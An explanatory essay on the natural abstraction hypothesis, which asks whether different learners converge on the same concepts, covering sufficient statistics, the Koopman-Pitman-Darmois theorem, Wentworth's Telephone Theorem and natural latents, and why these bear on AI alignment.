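# Do physics and statistics predict that different learners converge on the same concepts?

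## The question and the four claims inside it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the hypothesis, the physical world has short summaries that are good for prediction, and most systems that learn about the world, including humans, come to use the same ones. Most later discussion starts from the version that the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Machine-learning researchers have made similar conjectures about separately trained neural networks, and philosophers have long argued over natural kinds, meaning categories that belong to the world and not just to human convention.

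### A box of gas

The standard example is a sealed box of gas with about 10^23 particles. An exact description needs three position coordinates and three velocity components for each particle, or about 6 × 10^23 numbers. Yet three numbers (total energy, volume and particle count) contain nearly all the information useful for predicting what the gas will do a little later.

Collisions explain this. In a simple model, the particles are billiard balls of radius R in a row, with their centres a distance L apart. A ball that sets off with a small angular error Δθ hits the next ball off-centre by about LΔθ, and the struck ball leaves with an error of about (L/2R)Δθ. Each further collision multiplies the error by the same factor. If the centres are ten diameters apart, the factor is ten, so an error of a billionth of a degree grows to a full degree in nine collisions. Real measurements have finite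 precision, so each particle's path soon depends on digits that nobody measured.

By contrast, a small error in the total energy stays small, because collisions pass energy between particles without changing the total. The particle count and the volume of a sealed, rigid box do not change either. After a short time, an observer's best prediction comes from applying the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how particle velocities are distributed in a gas at a given temperature, to those three quantities. Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) point out in *The Plan 2025 Update* that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because none of them can measure the starting conditions exactly. The only exception would be an observer with perfect knowledge and enough computing power to follow every collision.

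Energy, volume and particle count together form an abstraction, or concept, which is a summary of a detailed system that keeps what some predictions need and drops the rest. A learner is any system that builds an internal model from data, such as a neural network, an animal or a person. In a neural network, the model takes the form of representations, which are the patterns of activity (usually vectors of numbers) that the network produces for its inputs.

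There is a decent argument that any learner that needs to predict gases will settle on energy or something equivalent. For example, pressure, temperature and volume carry the same information about an ideal gas as energy, volume and particle count do. Wentworth also allows for looser equivalents. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update*, he says that aliens with a radically different physics would still have energy conservation built into their predictions, though possibly only implicitly.

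The gas is also a very easy case because physicists know its conserved quantities, and there are few of them. Chaos alone does not guarantee a short summary, since a chaotic system could in principle conserve 10^23 minus ten million quantities, and the summary would have to list them all. Wentworth relies on examples to extend the argument beyond gases. A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict the gearbox. Billions of things could conceivably affect a sled's speed, from the wetness of the snow to the phase of the moon, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them makes the speed consistent. It is much less clear whether "tree" or "fairness" is a short, predictive summary of the kind that "energy" is.

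### Mutual information and conditional independence

Two ideas from probability theory make "keeps what the predictions need" precise. Suppose a box is hot or cold with equal chance, and two thermometers each show the right answer 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. They agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Someone who sees the first thermometer read "hot" should therefore raise the probability that the second reads "hot" from 50% to 82%.

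Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. For the two readings, the mutual information is about 0.32 bits. It is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

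Now suppose the observer already knows that the box is hot. The second thermometer reads "hot" with probability 90%, whatever the first one shows. The readings are conditionally independent given the temperature: all that they had to do with each other ran through it. Wentworth's formal notion of abstraction has this shape. Given the right short summaries, the remaining details of far-apart parts of a system are independent of one another. An engineer can describe a resistor by the rule V = IR and ignore its molecules, because their motions have no further bearing on a distant part of the circuit. (Statisticians have a related notion, the sufficient statistic, for a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about a stated unknown.)

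Not knowing a few inputs can leave an observer with almost no information about a function's output. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, Wentworth considers a function with a million input bits, whose output for each possible input was set by a coin flip. An observer who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2^50 possible inputs, very nearly half of which give the output 1. The known bits therefore provide, on average, less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions with many inputs behave like this. Quantities, such as energy, that stay predictable when a few inputs are missing are rare, which is a reason to think that different learners might end up with the same ones.

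### The hypothesis and its parts

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information relevant "far away" in space, time or some other sense. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions, and hopes to settle much of convergence by proving theorems.

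*Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) reviews the research programme and divides the convergence claim further. It starts with the weak claim that most learners use information from the same small pool, though each may use a different part of it. For example, one learner tracks a gear's angular velocity and another tracks its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom in it.

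That would still leave room for endless variation. A learner could track some weighted mixture of the gear's velocity and its temperature, and changing the weights gives a continuous family of possible concepts. A stronger claim is that the abstractions learners actually use are roughly discrete, so velocity is one and temperature is another, but the mixtures are not. Chan, Lang and Jenner expect some variation within each abstraction, since learners with different goals and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of it. The claim is that these versions differ too little for one abstraction to shade into the next.

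Even if natural abstractions form a shared, discrete pool, an AI system might use one set of them and people another. Another claim in the breakdown is that general-purpose learners can acquire all of them. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but needs only a few examples to form one. If this holds in general, people could learn an advanced AI's unfamiliar concepts, except any too detailed for a human brain to hold. The last claim is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to the relevant class of learners, which nobody has defined precisely. Wentworth's working guess was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", a description meant to fit both evolved brains and trained networks.

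Some of these claims have much more support than others. Hardly anyone disputes that the world allows some good summaries. But when Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote, no theorem in the programme implied that different learners find the same abstractions or showed that abstractions are discrete. They advised readers to base their beliefs mostly on other evidence.

### Four claims to keep apart

For weighing that evidence, a slightly different division works better:

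1. Short predictive summaries exist. This is Wentworth's abstractability.
2. Different learners find them. This is the core of convergence.
3. Different learners encode them in similar ways, so that translating from one learner's representation to another's is easy.
4. They are the summaries that humans use. This is human-compatibility.

Each of the four claims can be true while the next is false. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of random-looking digits. Together, the program and the seed determine every digit, so a short summary of the string exists. But if the generator is as secure as cryptographers intend, no learner with realistic computing power will recover the seed from the digits.

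Learners can also find the same information and store it incompatibly. The two descriptions of an ideal gas are a mild case, since a line of algebra turns one into the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner give an extreme case using a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. If one learner stores a concept plainly and another stores it scrambled, the mutual information between the two versions is as high as it can be, but nobody can in practice recover the plain version from the scrambled one. This is a gap in the theory, because results stated purely in terms of information do not distinguish plain storage from scrambled storage. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their mathematics covers what information has to be passed around far better than how to represent it.

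Image-recognition networks can share an encoding that is not already a human concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in several vision networks that respond when one side of a small image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These units seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated them, and everyday language has no word for what they detect. People grasp the idea quickly once someone explains it, so the example counts against the claim that humans already use the encodings networks share, but not against the claim that humans can learn them.

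### Two meanings of "universality"

In physics, "universality" describes the systems a learner might study. It means that systems with different microscopic details can share the same large-scale behaviour. For example, a fluid near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, follows the same power laws as certain magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

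In research on neural networks, "universality" refers to the learners themselves. Olah and colleagues conjectured that analogous features (directions in a layer's activity that track some property of the input) and analogous circuits of connected features form across different models and tasks. They called their evidence anecdotal. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) offers more evidence. It reports that, for pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features typically reproduce 89–98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits. "Feature universality" is a safer name for this idea, because universality in physics does not imply it. Even if two magnets obey the same law, two networks trained on magnets can represent that law in unrelated ways.

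In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader conjecture about whole representations, that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They note that learners with different sensors may never fully agree, since touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading, that models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a strong one, that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. The four claims above need only the modest reading.

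### Why it matters for AI safety

People state what they want in terms of high-level concepts such as trees, families and honesty, not particle positions. To act on those wishes, an AI system needs some internal counterpart of the concepts. Interpretability researchers, who try to understand a network from its internal activity, must also translate what they find into terms that people use. *Convergence of abstractions* argues that both jobs should be easier if the environment largely determines which abstractions a learner ends up with. The concept would already be in the system, and the remaining work would be to find it and get the system to act on it.

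Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which the AI's concepts are so foreign that human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into them, or only at extreme length. The AI then cannot reliably follow instructions, because the words in them have no accurate counterpart in the model. Interpretability research can find only loose correlations that break in new situations. Wentworth gave a roughly 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, is basically right to expect such alien concepts.

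Yudkowsky's reply was more qualified than that summary. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He saw the problem in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. "Easy to understand" is one, since easiness is not a property of the environment, and he counts human values as another. If that is right, the hypothesis could hold across most of physics and fail for the concepts that alignment needs most. He also raised a doubt that no result about shared concepts would remove, which is that current training methods may not be able to make a model act on the right concept even if the model contains it.

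## Theorems on when data have a short summary

Statistics has an exact theory of when a short summary of data loses no information. The theory is relevant to the claim that short predictive summaries exist, and Wentworth hoped for a time to derive the general form of natural abstractions from it.

### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any quantity calculated from data, such as an average or a maximum. In 1922 the British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the term "sufficient" for a statistic that loses no information about the parameter, the unknown quantity of interest. (He had noticed the property two years earlier, according to Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Sufficient Statistics*.) Formally, a statistic is sufficient if, given its value, the probabilities of the possible datasets no longer depend on the parameter.

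Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias ten times and gets seven heads. The seven heads could have come in any of 120 orders, and given seven heads, each order has probability 1/120 whatever the coin's bias. Once the number of heads is known, the order adds no information about the bias, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias.

An easier test is the factorization criterion. Write p(x|θ) for the probability (or probability density) of data x when the parameter is θ. A statistic T is sufficient exactly when this splits into two factors:

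p(x|θ) = a(T(x), θ) · b(x)

The first factor involves the data only through T, and the second does not involve the parameter. For a coin with probability θ of heads, any particular sequence of ten flips with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, so only the number of heads matters, not their order.

### A distribution that compresses and one that does not

Now take n independent measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The product of their densities has the exponent −Σ(xᵢ − μ)²/2σ², which expands to −(Σxᵢ² − 2μΣxᵢ + nμ²)/2σ². The data enter this expression only through the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares, so these two numbers summarize the data however large n is. They carry the same information as the sample mean and variance.

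For example, the samples {1, 2, 6} and {0, 4, 5} both have sum 9 and sum of squares 41. Anyone who assumes a normal distribution must draw the same conclusions from both. Both samples have mean 3, so neither is evidence for μ = 2 over μ = 4.

The Cauchy distribution is also a symmetric hump, but extreme values are far more common. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), where θ is the centre. Under this model, {1, 2, 6} favours a centre of 2 over a centre of 4 by about 7.4 to 1, because the 6 can plausibly be a stray value. {0, 4, 5} favours 4 over 2 by the same margin. The two datasets have the same mean and variance, so those two numbers leave out information about the centre.

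A lossless summary of n Cauchy measurements needs n numbers, because it can drop only the order in which the measurements came. Multiplying the n Cauchy densities gives one over a polynomial in θ, whose roots are the complex numbers xᵢ ± √−1. Someone who knows how the likelihood varies with θ could therefore work out every measurement.

### The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

In the mid-1930s three mathematicians independently worked out which distributions, like the normal distribution, produce data that have a short summary. Georges Darmois published in 1935, and E. J. G. Pitman and Koopman published in 1936, Koopman in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*.

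Their theorem applies to independent and identically distributed samples, meaning that every sample comes from the same distribution and none affects the others. The densities and the summary must be smooth, and the range of possible values (the support) must not depend on the parameter. Under these conditions, a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the sample grows exists if and only if the density has the form

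p(x|θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here g(x) is a list of D features of a single sample, and f(θ) is a list of D weights that depend on the parameter. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The factor h(x) does not depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the total probability equal one. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. The sufficient statistic is the sum of the features over all samples, Σg(xᵢ). For the normal distribution, the features are x and x², with weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). Coin flips and Poisson counts also belong to exponential families.

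The proof uses log-odds relative to a fixed reference value θ₀. For each sample x and each possible θ, ln[p(x|θ)/p(x|θ₀)] measures how strongly x favours θ over θ₀. Plotting this against θ gives one curve per sample. Log-odds from independent samples add, so the evidence in the whole dataset is the sum of these curves. Any sufficient statistic must determine the total curve, because a different curve would lead to different conclusions about θ.

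If the statistic consists of only D numbers and there are more than D samples, small changes to the samples can move the total curve in at most D independent directions, because the curve depends on the data only through those D numbers. We can fix some of the samples at values where small changes to them already move the curve in as many independent directions as possible. Changing one more sample, whatever its value, then adds no new direction. Each sample's curve must therefore be a weighted sum of the same D curves f₁(θ), …, f_D(θ), plus a part that does not depend on the sample. The weights are the features g₁(x), …, g_D(x), and taking exponentials gives the formula above.

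Uniform distributions show why the condition on the support matters. Suppose readings come with equal density from anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ. After readings of 2.1, 0.4 and 3.7, every θ below 3.7 is impossible, and any larger θ has likelihood 1/θ³. The two smaller readings could have been anything between 0 and 3.7 without changing this likelihood. The maximum is sufficient for any number of readings, although these distributions are not an exponential family. The theorem's proof fails here because a reading above θ has density zero, which makes its log-odds infinite. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys left the support condition out of his *Theory of Probability*, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out, and Wentworth left it out of his own version until a reader corrected him.

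Smoothness matters for a different reason. Another reader asked Wentworth why one could not pack a whole dataset into a single number, for example by interleaving digits so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Such a packing loses nothing, but it is not smooth, and Wentworth's proof assumes differentiability. Without some such assumption, counting dimensions does not measure the size of a summary at all. (Some discrete cases are covered too: in *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (1960), Jeffreys extended the result to parameters and observations with separate, countable values.)

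### Energy as a sufficient statistic

Physicists used exponential families long before statisticians named them. For a gas in contact with a large heat reservoir at temperature T, the probability of a microscopic state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is an exponential family with a single feature, the energy, and weight −1/kT. Mandelbrot (1962), in *The Role of Sufficiency and of Estimation in Thermodynamics*, pointed out the connection. The energy is a sufficient statistic for the temperature, so someone who knows the energy would learn nothing more about the temperature from the positions and velocities of all 10^23 particles. Mandelbrot also credits the physicist Leo Szilard with an earlier proof that, under regularity conditions, only distributions of this form have a single-number sufficient statistic.

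An isolated box of gas has a fixed energy and no reservoir, so it has no temperature in this sense. Mandelbrot, in *Temperature Fluctuation* (1989), treats its temperature as a statistical estimate of the temperature of a reservoir that the box could have been in contact with. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula gives the temperature at which the observed energy would be the average energy, and Josiah Willard Gibbs's gives the temperature at which it would be the most likely energy. For a single atom of an ideal gas, the two estimates differ by a factor of three. For N atoms the relative difference is about 2/(3N), which for 10^23 atoms is less than one part in 10^23.

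This is a small example of convergence. Two learners using different but equally defensible methods disagree about one atom but agree about a box of gas, provided they share a model in which energy is the relevant feature.

Exponential families also matter for Wentworth's programme because their members have maximum entropy for given averages of the features. This means that, among all distributions with those averages, they are the most spread out and assume the least beyond the averages. (This is exact when h(x) is constant; otherwise, entropy is measured relative to h.) Fixing the average energy gives the gas distribution above, and fixing a mean and a variance gives the normal distribution. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2025) also derives exponential families. It shows that if the order of a sequence of observations does not matter, then learning the averages of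 some features gives predictions of exponential form for further observations.

### Wentworth's generalization to networks

The parts of an engine or a tree differ from one another and interact, so independent, identically distributed samples are a poor model of them. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth relaxes both assumptions.

He begins with variables that are independent given the parameter but need not be alike, such as the results of many different experiments that all bear on the same physical constants. If a D-number summary is sufficient, then all but at most D of the variables must have the exponential form. The exceptions arise because a summary of D numbers can simply copy D of the measurements, and a copied measurement can depend on the parameter in any way whatever. With a thousand experiments and a three-number summary, at least 997 of the experiments must fit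 the exponential form. (For identically distributed samples the exceptions disappear, since swapping an exception with an ordinary sample must leave the distribution unchanged.)

Next he allows the variables to interact, provided the network of direct influences is sparse. A variable's neighbours are its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Exceptions now come in clumps, because an exceptional variable can also prevent the variables around it from having the form. If each variable has at most k neighbours, there are fewer than k²D exceptions.

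Wentworth's example is the wiring of a circuit of two-input logic gates, where each output feeds two other gates. Counting a gate's two inputs, the two gates it feeds and the other input to each of those gates gives k = 6, so the bound is 36D. If a two-number summary is sufficient, fewer than 72 variables can depart from the exponential form, so in a system of a million variables at least 999,929 must follow it.

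The bound weakens quickly as the summary grows. If the summary has 28,000 numbers, still under 3% of the size of the system, 36D exceeds a million and the theorem rules out nothing. It also rules out nothing if one variable is directly connected to most of the others, since that variable's neighbourhood could then include nearly the whole system. The result is strong for gases and probably much weaker for systems such as economies, where a single interest rate affects almost everyone.

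Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a formal proof in which only some regularity conditions still need clarifying. They also extended the result to networks whose links have no causal direction.

### The step from the theorem to concepts

It is difficult to get from the theorem to claims about abstractions. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, argued that the theorem comes close to assuming its own conclusion. He distinguished the thing to learn about, such as the information that distant parts of a system share, from a summary of what the observations reveal about it. The theorem assumes that a short summary of the observations exists, and Soares thought the exponential form was only a small step from there. He agreed that short summaries are common in real life but wanted to know why, which the theorem does not explain.

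Wentworth had assumed that if the quantity to be learned about was small, the summary of the data would be small too. He conceded that he had kept confusing the two sizes and that this was a big gap in his theorems. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, for example, is a single number, but an exact summary of what n measurements reveal about it has n entries. So someone has to show both that little information survives over long distances and that a short summary of a learner's observations can capture that information.

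Sufficiency also depends on the choice of model and parameter. *Sufficient statistic paradox* notes that the mean and variance are sufficient if the data are normal, but cannot be used to tell whether the data are normal. Someone who keeps only those two numbers cannot distinguish {1, 2, 6} from {0, 4, 5}, and has lost the data needed to switch to a Cauchy model later. Changing the parameter also changes the summary. For example, the pixels that help identify the animal in a photograph are not the ones that would show a scratch on the lens. Statisticians usually choose the parameter in advance, but a brain or a neural network has to acquire its own. Predictive sufficiency, which Shalizi's notebook also covers, is closer to what a learner needs. It requires a summary of the past that predicts future observations as well as the whole past does, with no parameter specified. The classical theorem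 does not settle when such summaries are short.

### The maximum-entropy conjecture

Wentworth wanted to use the generalized theorem for more than constraining statistical models. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), he conjectured that, given the right high-level abstractions, the low-level details of most real systems follow a maximum-entropy distribution whose features are sums of local terms. If so, researchers would know the mathematical form of an abstraction before looking for one, which would make abstractions much easier to compute.

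Wentworth had two partial arguments. One used his Telephone Theorem, which concerns information passing through a long series of layers. Each layer mixes the possibilities, and mixing never lowers entropy. Over many layers, everything except a few conserved averages should therefore be lost, leaving a maximum-entropy distribution. Wentworth checked this numerically on small systems, but called the argument hand-wavy. Because the layers form a single line, he also could not use it to show that the features are sums over local parts of a system.

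The other argument, which used the generalized theorem, started with a full description of a system and repeatedly replaced one variable with a new random draw, given the current values of all the others. Only information stored redundantly survives this resampling, and Wentworth identified natural abstractions with that information. If the resampled system still had a sparse network structure given its original state, and if the surviving information was small, the theorem would give the exponential form.

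Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of the sparse structure was wrong, and that he thought the whole maximum-entropy statement was 80% likely to be false. He also said it was unclear how relevant the generalized theorem was to abstractions. The error does not affect the theorem, but it removes the main argument that natural abstractions satisfy its assumptions.

### Diaconis's paradox and approximate summaries

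The statistician Persi Diaconis described a paradox in 1988. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers that people can interpret. The theorem that short exact summaries require exponential families seems to make this impossible unless nature follows "highly specialized laws which no one really believes" (quoted in *Sufficient statistic paradox*). Yet modern statisticians use far richer classes of distributions with great success.

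Diaconis suggested relaxing the theorem's requirements by letting the summary grow with the data or keep only nearly all the information. For identical samples, Wentworth's version of the theorem applies at any fixed sample size, as long as the summary has fewer numbers than the data. So if a smooth, exact summary grows more slowly than the data, the distribution belongs to an exponential family, and a summary of fixed size exists anyway. Letting the summary grow helps mainly when the data are of different kinds. In Wentworth's example of measuring a car, a measurement occasionally gives information that no earlier one did, and the summary needs a new entry.

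Accepting an approximate summary is a much better way around the exact theorem. For large Cauchy samples, the median alone locates the centre about as precisely as the best possible method would using 81% of the data. The best estimate of the centre, together with a measure of its precision, keeps nearly all the information that a large sample gives about the centre. The theorem's sharp distinction between normal and Cauchy distributions therefore matters little to a learner that can tolerate a small loss of information.

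Even within exponential families, an exact summary can be wasteful. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, note that storing the exact counts for n draws from k categories takes about (k − 1) log n bits. For a million rolls of a die, that is about 100 bits. But those rolls fix each face's probability only to within roughly a thousandth, so around half of the bits record noise that a learner with limited memory has little reason to keep.

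For the same reason, some recent claims about machine learning are too strong. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes from the theorem that, without further assumptions or prior knowledge, only exponential families are practically learnable from finite samples, because consistent estimation is otherwise impossible. But the sample median of Cauchy data converges to the true centre as the sample grows, even though the Cauchy family has no fixed-size sufficient statistic. The paper does acknowledge that exponential families often approximate other distributions well. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) more cautiously treats exponential families as a standard reference model for the representations of finite agents.

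Wentworth expects that systems with approximate short summaries will be approximately exponential, because each step of his proof is smooth. This is plausible, but he has not given a theorem that bounds the departure from exponential form in terms of the summary's approximation error. The approximate version is probably the one that matters for abstractions like "tree".

### The opposite complaint

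Soares thought the theorem assumed too much to explain anything. *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that the theorem also restricts learners less than it appears to, because data can have a short summary without being independent.

For example, the prices of many assets might all move in a day by random amounts scaled by one hidden level of volatility. The moves are not independent, since one large move makes others more likely. But if the moves are normal with mean zero given the volatility, the sum of their squares is sufficient for any parameter that governs the volatility. This holds even though the joint distribution of the moves can have heavy tails and need not belong to an exponential family. The example is consistent with Wentworth's theorem because the hidden volatility affects every asset, so the network is not sparse.

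The post's own argument starts from symmetry. If the order of the observations does not matter, a learner can replace them with their power sums Σxᵢ, Σxᵢ², Σxᵢ³ and so on. If conclusions depend only on the first m of these, the learner can store m numbers and discard the data. This avoids the independence assumption, but unless the first m power sums are enough, the learner may need n of them for n observations, which does not compress the data. The argument has the same gap that Soares found in Wentworth's, as it assumes that a short summary exists without explaining why.

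The post also builds distributions that have a fixed number of features without being exponential families, by replacing entropy with related measures. Some of these have power-law tails, which are common in nature. In a thought experiment about a sheet of carbon containing two isotopes, several of the resulting models match the same measured area and mass but give very different probabilities for the isotopes within a single hexagonal cell. Learners could therefore agree completely on a summary and still disagree about the underlying details. A commenter on the post said it was hard to see which real systems should follow such distributions, whereas one can look for independence in the world. The post also notes a limit to the symmetry argument: shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the evidence that it shows a cat, so a theory of visual concepts would need other symmetries, such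 as approximate insensitivity to shifts and blurring.

### What the theorems support among the four claims

The theorems support the claim that short summaries exist only under certain conditions. If a system's distribution belongs to an exponential family with few features, as it does for gases, an exact short summary certainly exists. Elsewhere, the theorems describe what must be true if an exact short summary exists. They do not show that such summaries are common, and approximate ones can exist without the exponential form.

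A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic. So if two learners use the same model, look for the same parameter, and compress the data as far as possible without losing information about that parameter, each learner's summary can be calculated from the other's. This is a convergence result, but it assumes those three conditions, and the convergence claim is mostly about whether actual learners meet them.

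*Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference* (2025) applies the same idea to how neural networks encode data. It argues that if a network compresses each dataset from an exponential family with p parameters to p numbers, and preserves the likelihood exactly, its output must match the standard sufficient statistic up to a map that is invertible almost everywhere, at least locally. This ensures that the outputs of two such networks can be translated into each other in principle, but the translation need not be simple, since an invertible map can be highly nonlinear.

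The mathematics does not involve human concepts. A person who looks at {1, 2, 6} will probably notice that the 6 stands apart from the rest, but the normal distribution's perfect two-number summary leaves this out.

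## Theorems on what separate observers must share

A sufficient statistic summarizes the information in data about a parameter chosen in advance. Wentworth's later theorems don't require such a parameter. They concern the information that one part of the world contains about another. Observers of different parts could have this information in common.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth likens physical influence to the game of Telephone, in which players stand in a line and each whispers a message to the next. Heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through successive shells of air, and the thermometer can register only what every shell passes on. Formally, the layers X₀, X₁, X₂, …, where X₀ is the source, form a Markov chain, in which each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it.

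The argument has four steps:

1. Everything a layer reveals about the source came through the previous layer. The mutual information I(X₀;Xₙ) therefore never rises as n grows.
2. Mutual information cannot be negative. If it starts out finite, it must settle towards some limit, possibly zero.
3. The loss at each step equals I(X₀;Xₙ | Xₙ₊₁), the information about the source that layer n has and layer n+1 lacks. Near the limit this loss is close to zero, so neighbouring layers support the same conclusions about the source.
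4. Those conclusions are a quantity that an observer can calculate from either layer. Write fₙ(Xₙ) for the probabilities of the possible sources given layer n. Then fₙ(Xₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Xₙ₊₁) become equal in the limit.

Wentworth calls this kind of equality a deterministic constraint. Conservation of energy is an example when the layers are snapshots of a sealed box of gas at successive times.

Suppose the first player randomly chooses a long or a short message, and randomly chooses the word "dish" or "fish". Each later player hears the length correctly but mistakes one word for the other 10% of the time. The first player's message contains two bits of information. The second player has 1.53 bits of information about it, the third has 1.32, and the eleventh has 1.008. The total approaches the one bit that encodes the length. In the long run, each kind of information either survives almost perfectly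 at every step or disappears.

Information survives copying more easily when there are redundant copies. Suppose someone cuts a string to match another, then cuts a third to match the second, and so on, with a typical error of 1 mm each time. The hundredth copy is typically off by 10 mm. If every string in a layer instead serves as the model for two new ones, the average length picks up less error at each layer because the independent errors partly cancel. That average is typically off by no more than about 1 mm, however many layers there are. Individual strings still differ from their models, but the averages of successive layers get closer to each other. Wentworth suspects that all constraints that become exact only in the limit are averages of this sort, but he has not proved it.

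*Natural Abstractions* gives a formal proof of the theorem and reasons to interpret it cautiously. One is that the theorem describes infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts matter at moderate distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy its effect is lost in noise. At any finite distance the constraints may be inexact, and the theorem gives no limit on the error. Wentworth agreed, and later said the finite case had been harder than he expected.

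The theorem also does not limit how much information survives. Wentworth had written that it "basically proved" that the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorem does not limit the size of the summary. Wentworth conceded this too, explaining that intuitions from physics had led him to assume there would be few exact constraints, which is arguably false in general. For example, a chain of computers that copy a file with error correction can preserve billions of bits indefinitely. The theorem is therefore good evidence about the form of long-range information but weak evidence that short summaries exist.

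### Redundant information

The Telephone Theorem requires someone to choose the layers, and different choices can give different summaries. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses repetition instead of distance, defining an abstraction as a function of information that an observer could get from many different parts of a system. For example, an observer can work out how fast a whole gear turns from any small patch of it, given the average velocity of the patch's atoms and the patch's distance from the axle, but can't work out the velocity of a single atom from a patch on the other side.

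The formal definition of redundant information uses the same one-variable-at-a-time resampling as the maximum-entropy argument. Redundant information is I(X⁰;X^∞), the mutual information between the original state X⁰ and the state X^∞ after endless resampling.

The earlier pair of thermometers, each right 90% of the time, shows why the definition needs many variables. If one thermometer's reading is redrawn based on the other's, the two match 82% of the time. Each redraw works like another player in the game, and after ten redraws less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the original readings remains. With a thousand thermometers in a hot box, about 900 read "hot" at any time, so a reading redrawn based on all the others is likely to be "hot" too. The information then lasts for an astronomically long time, although only an infinite collection would keep it forever.

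Wentworth expected any summary from the Telephone Theorem to be a function of this redundant information, whatever layers one chose. Chan, Lang and Jenner could find only a proof sketch. Wentworth described the work as having "physics-level rigor" and expected subtle errors in how it handled infinite limits.

### Natural latents

According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, the biggest problem with this mathematics was that it handled approximation poorly, and a new concept, the natural latent, "basically solved" that problem. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a box in a model of thermometer readings. Two models can make identical predictions with different latent variables. This is a serious problem for the claim that good predictors must share concepts, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made it famous.

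In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains it with Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent he uses.

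The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. In symbols, P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ)·P(X₂|Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone reveals the latent. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For example, if two strings of ten random bits have the same first five bits and are otherwise independent, those five bits are a natural latent, because either string reveals them and the strings have nothing else in common. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is an approximate natural latent for well-separated chunks. Each chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about those of another.

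The translation theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Under that assumption, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant, which makes it natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that, given Bob's latent, Alice's was equally likely to be red or blue. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given Bob's latent, so the colour calculated from X₁ would be independent of the colour calculated from X₂, and the two would disagree half the time. But redundancy means they never disagree, so Bob's latent must determine the colour.

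For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob can also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

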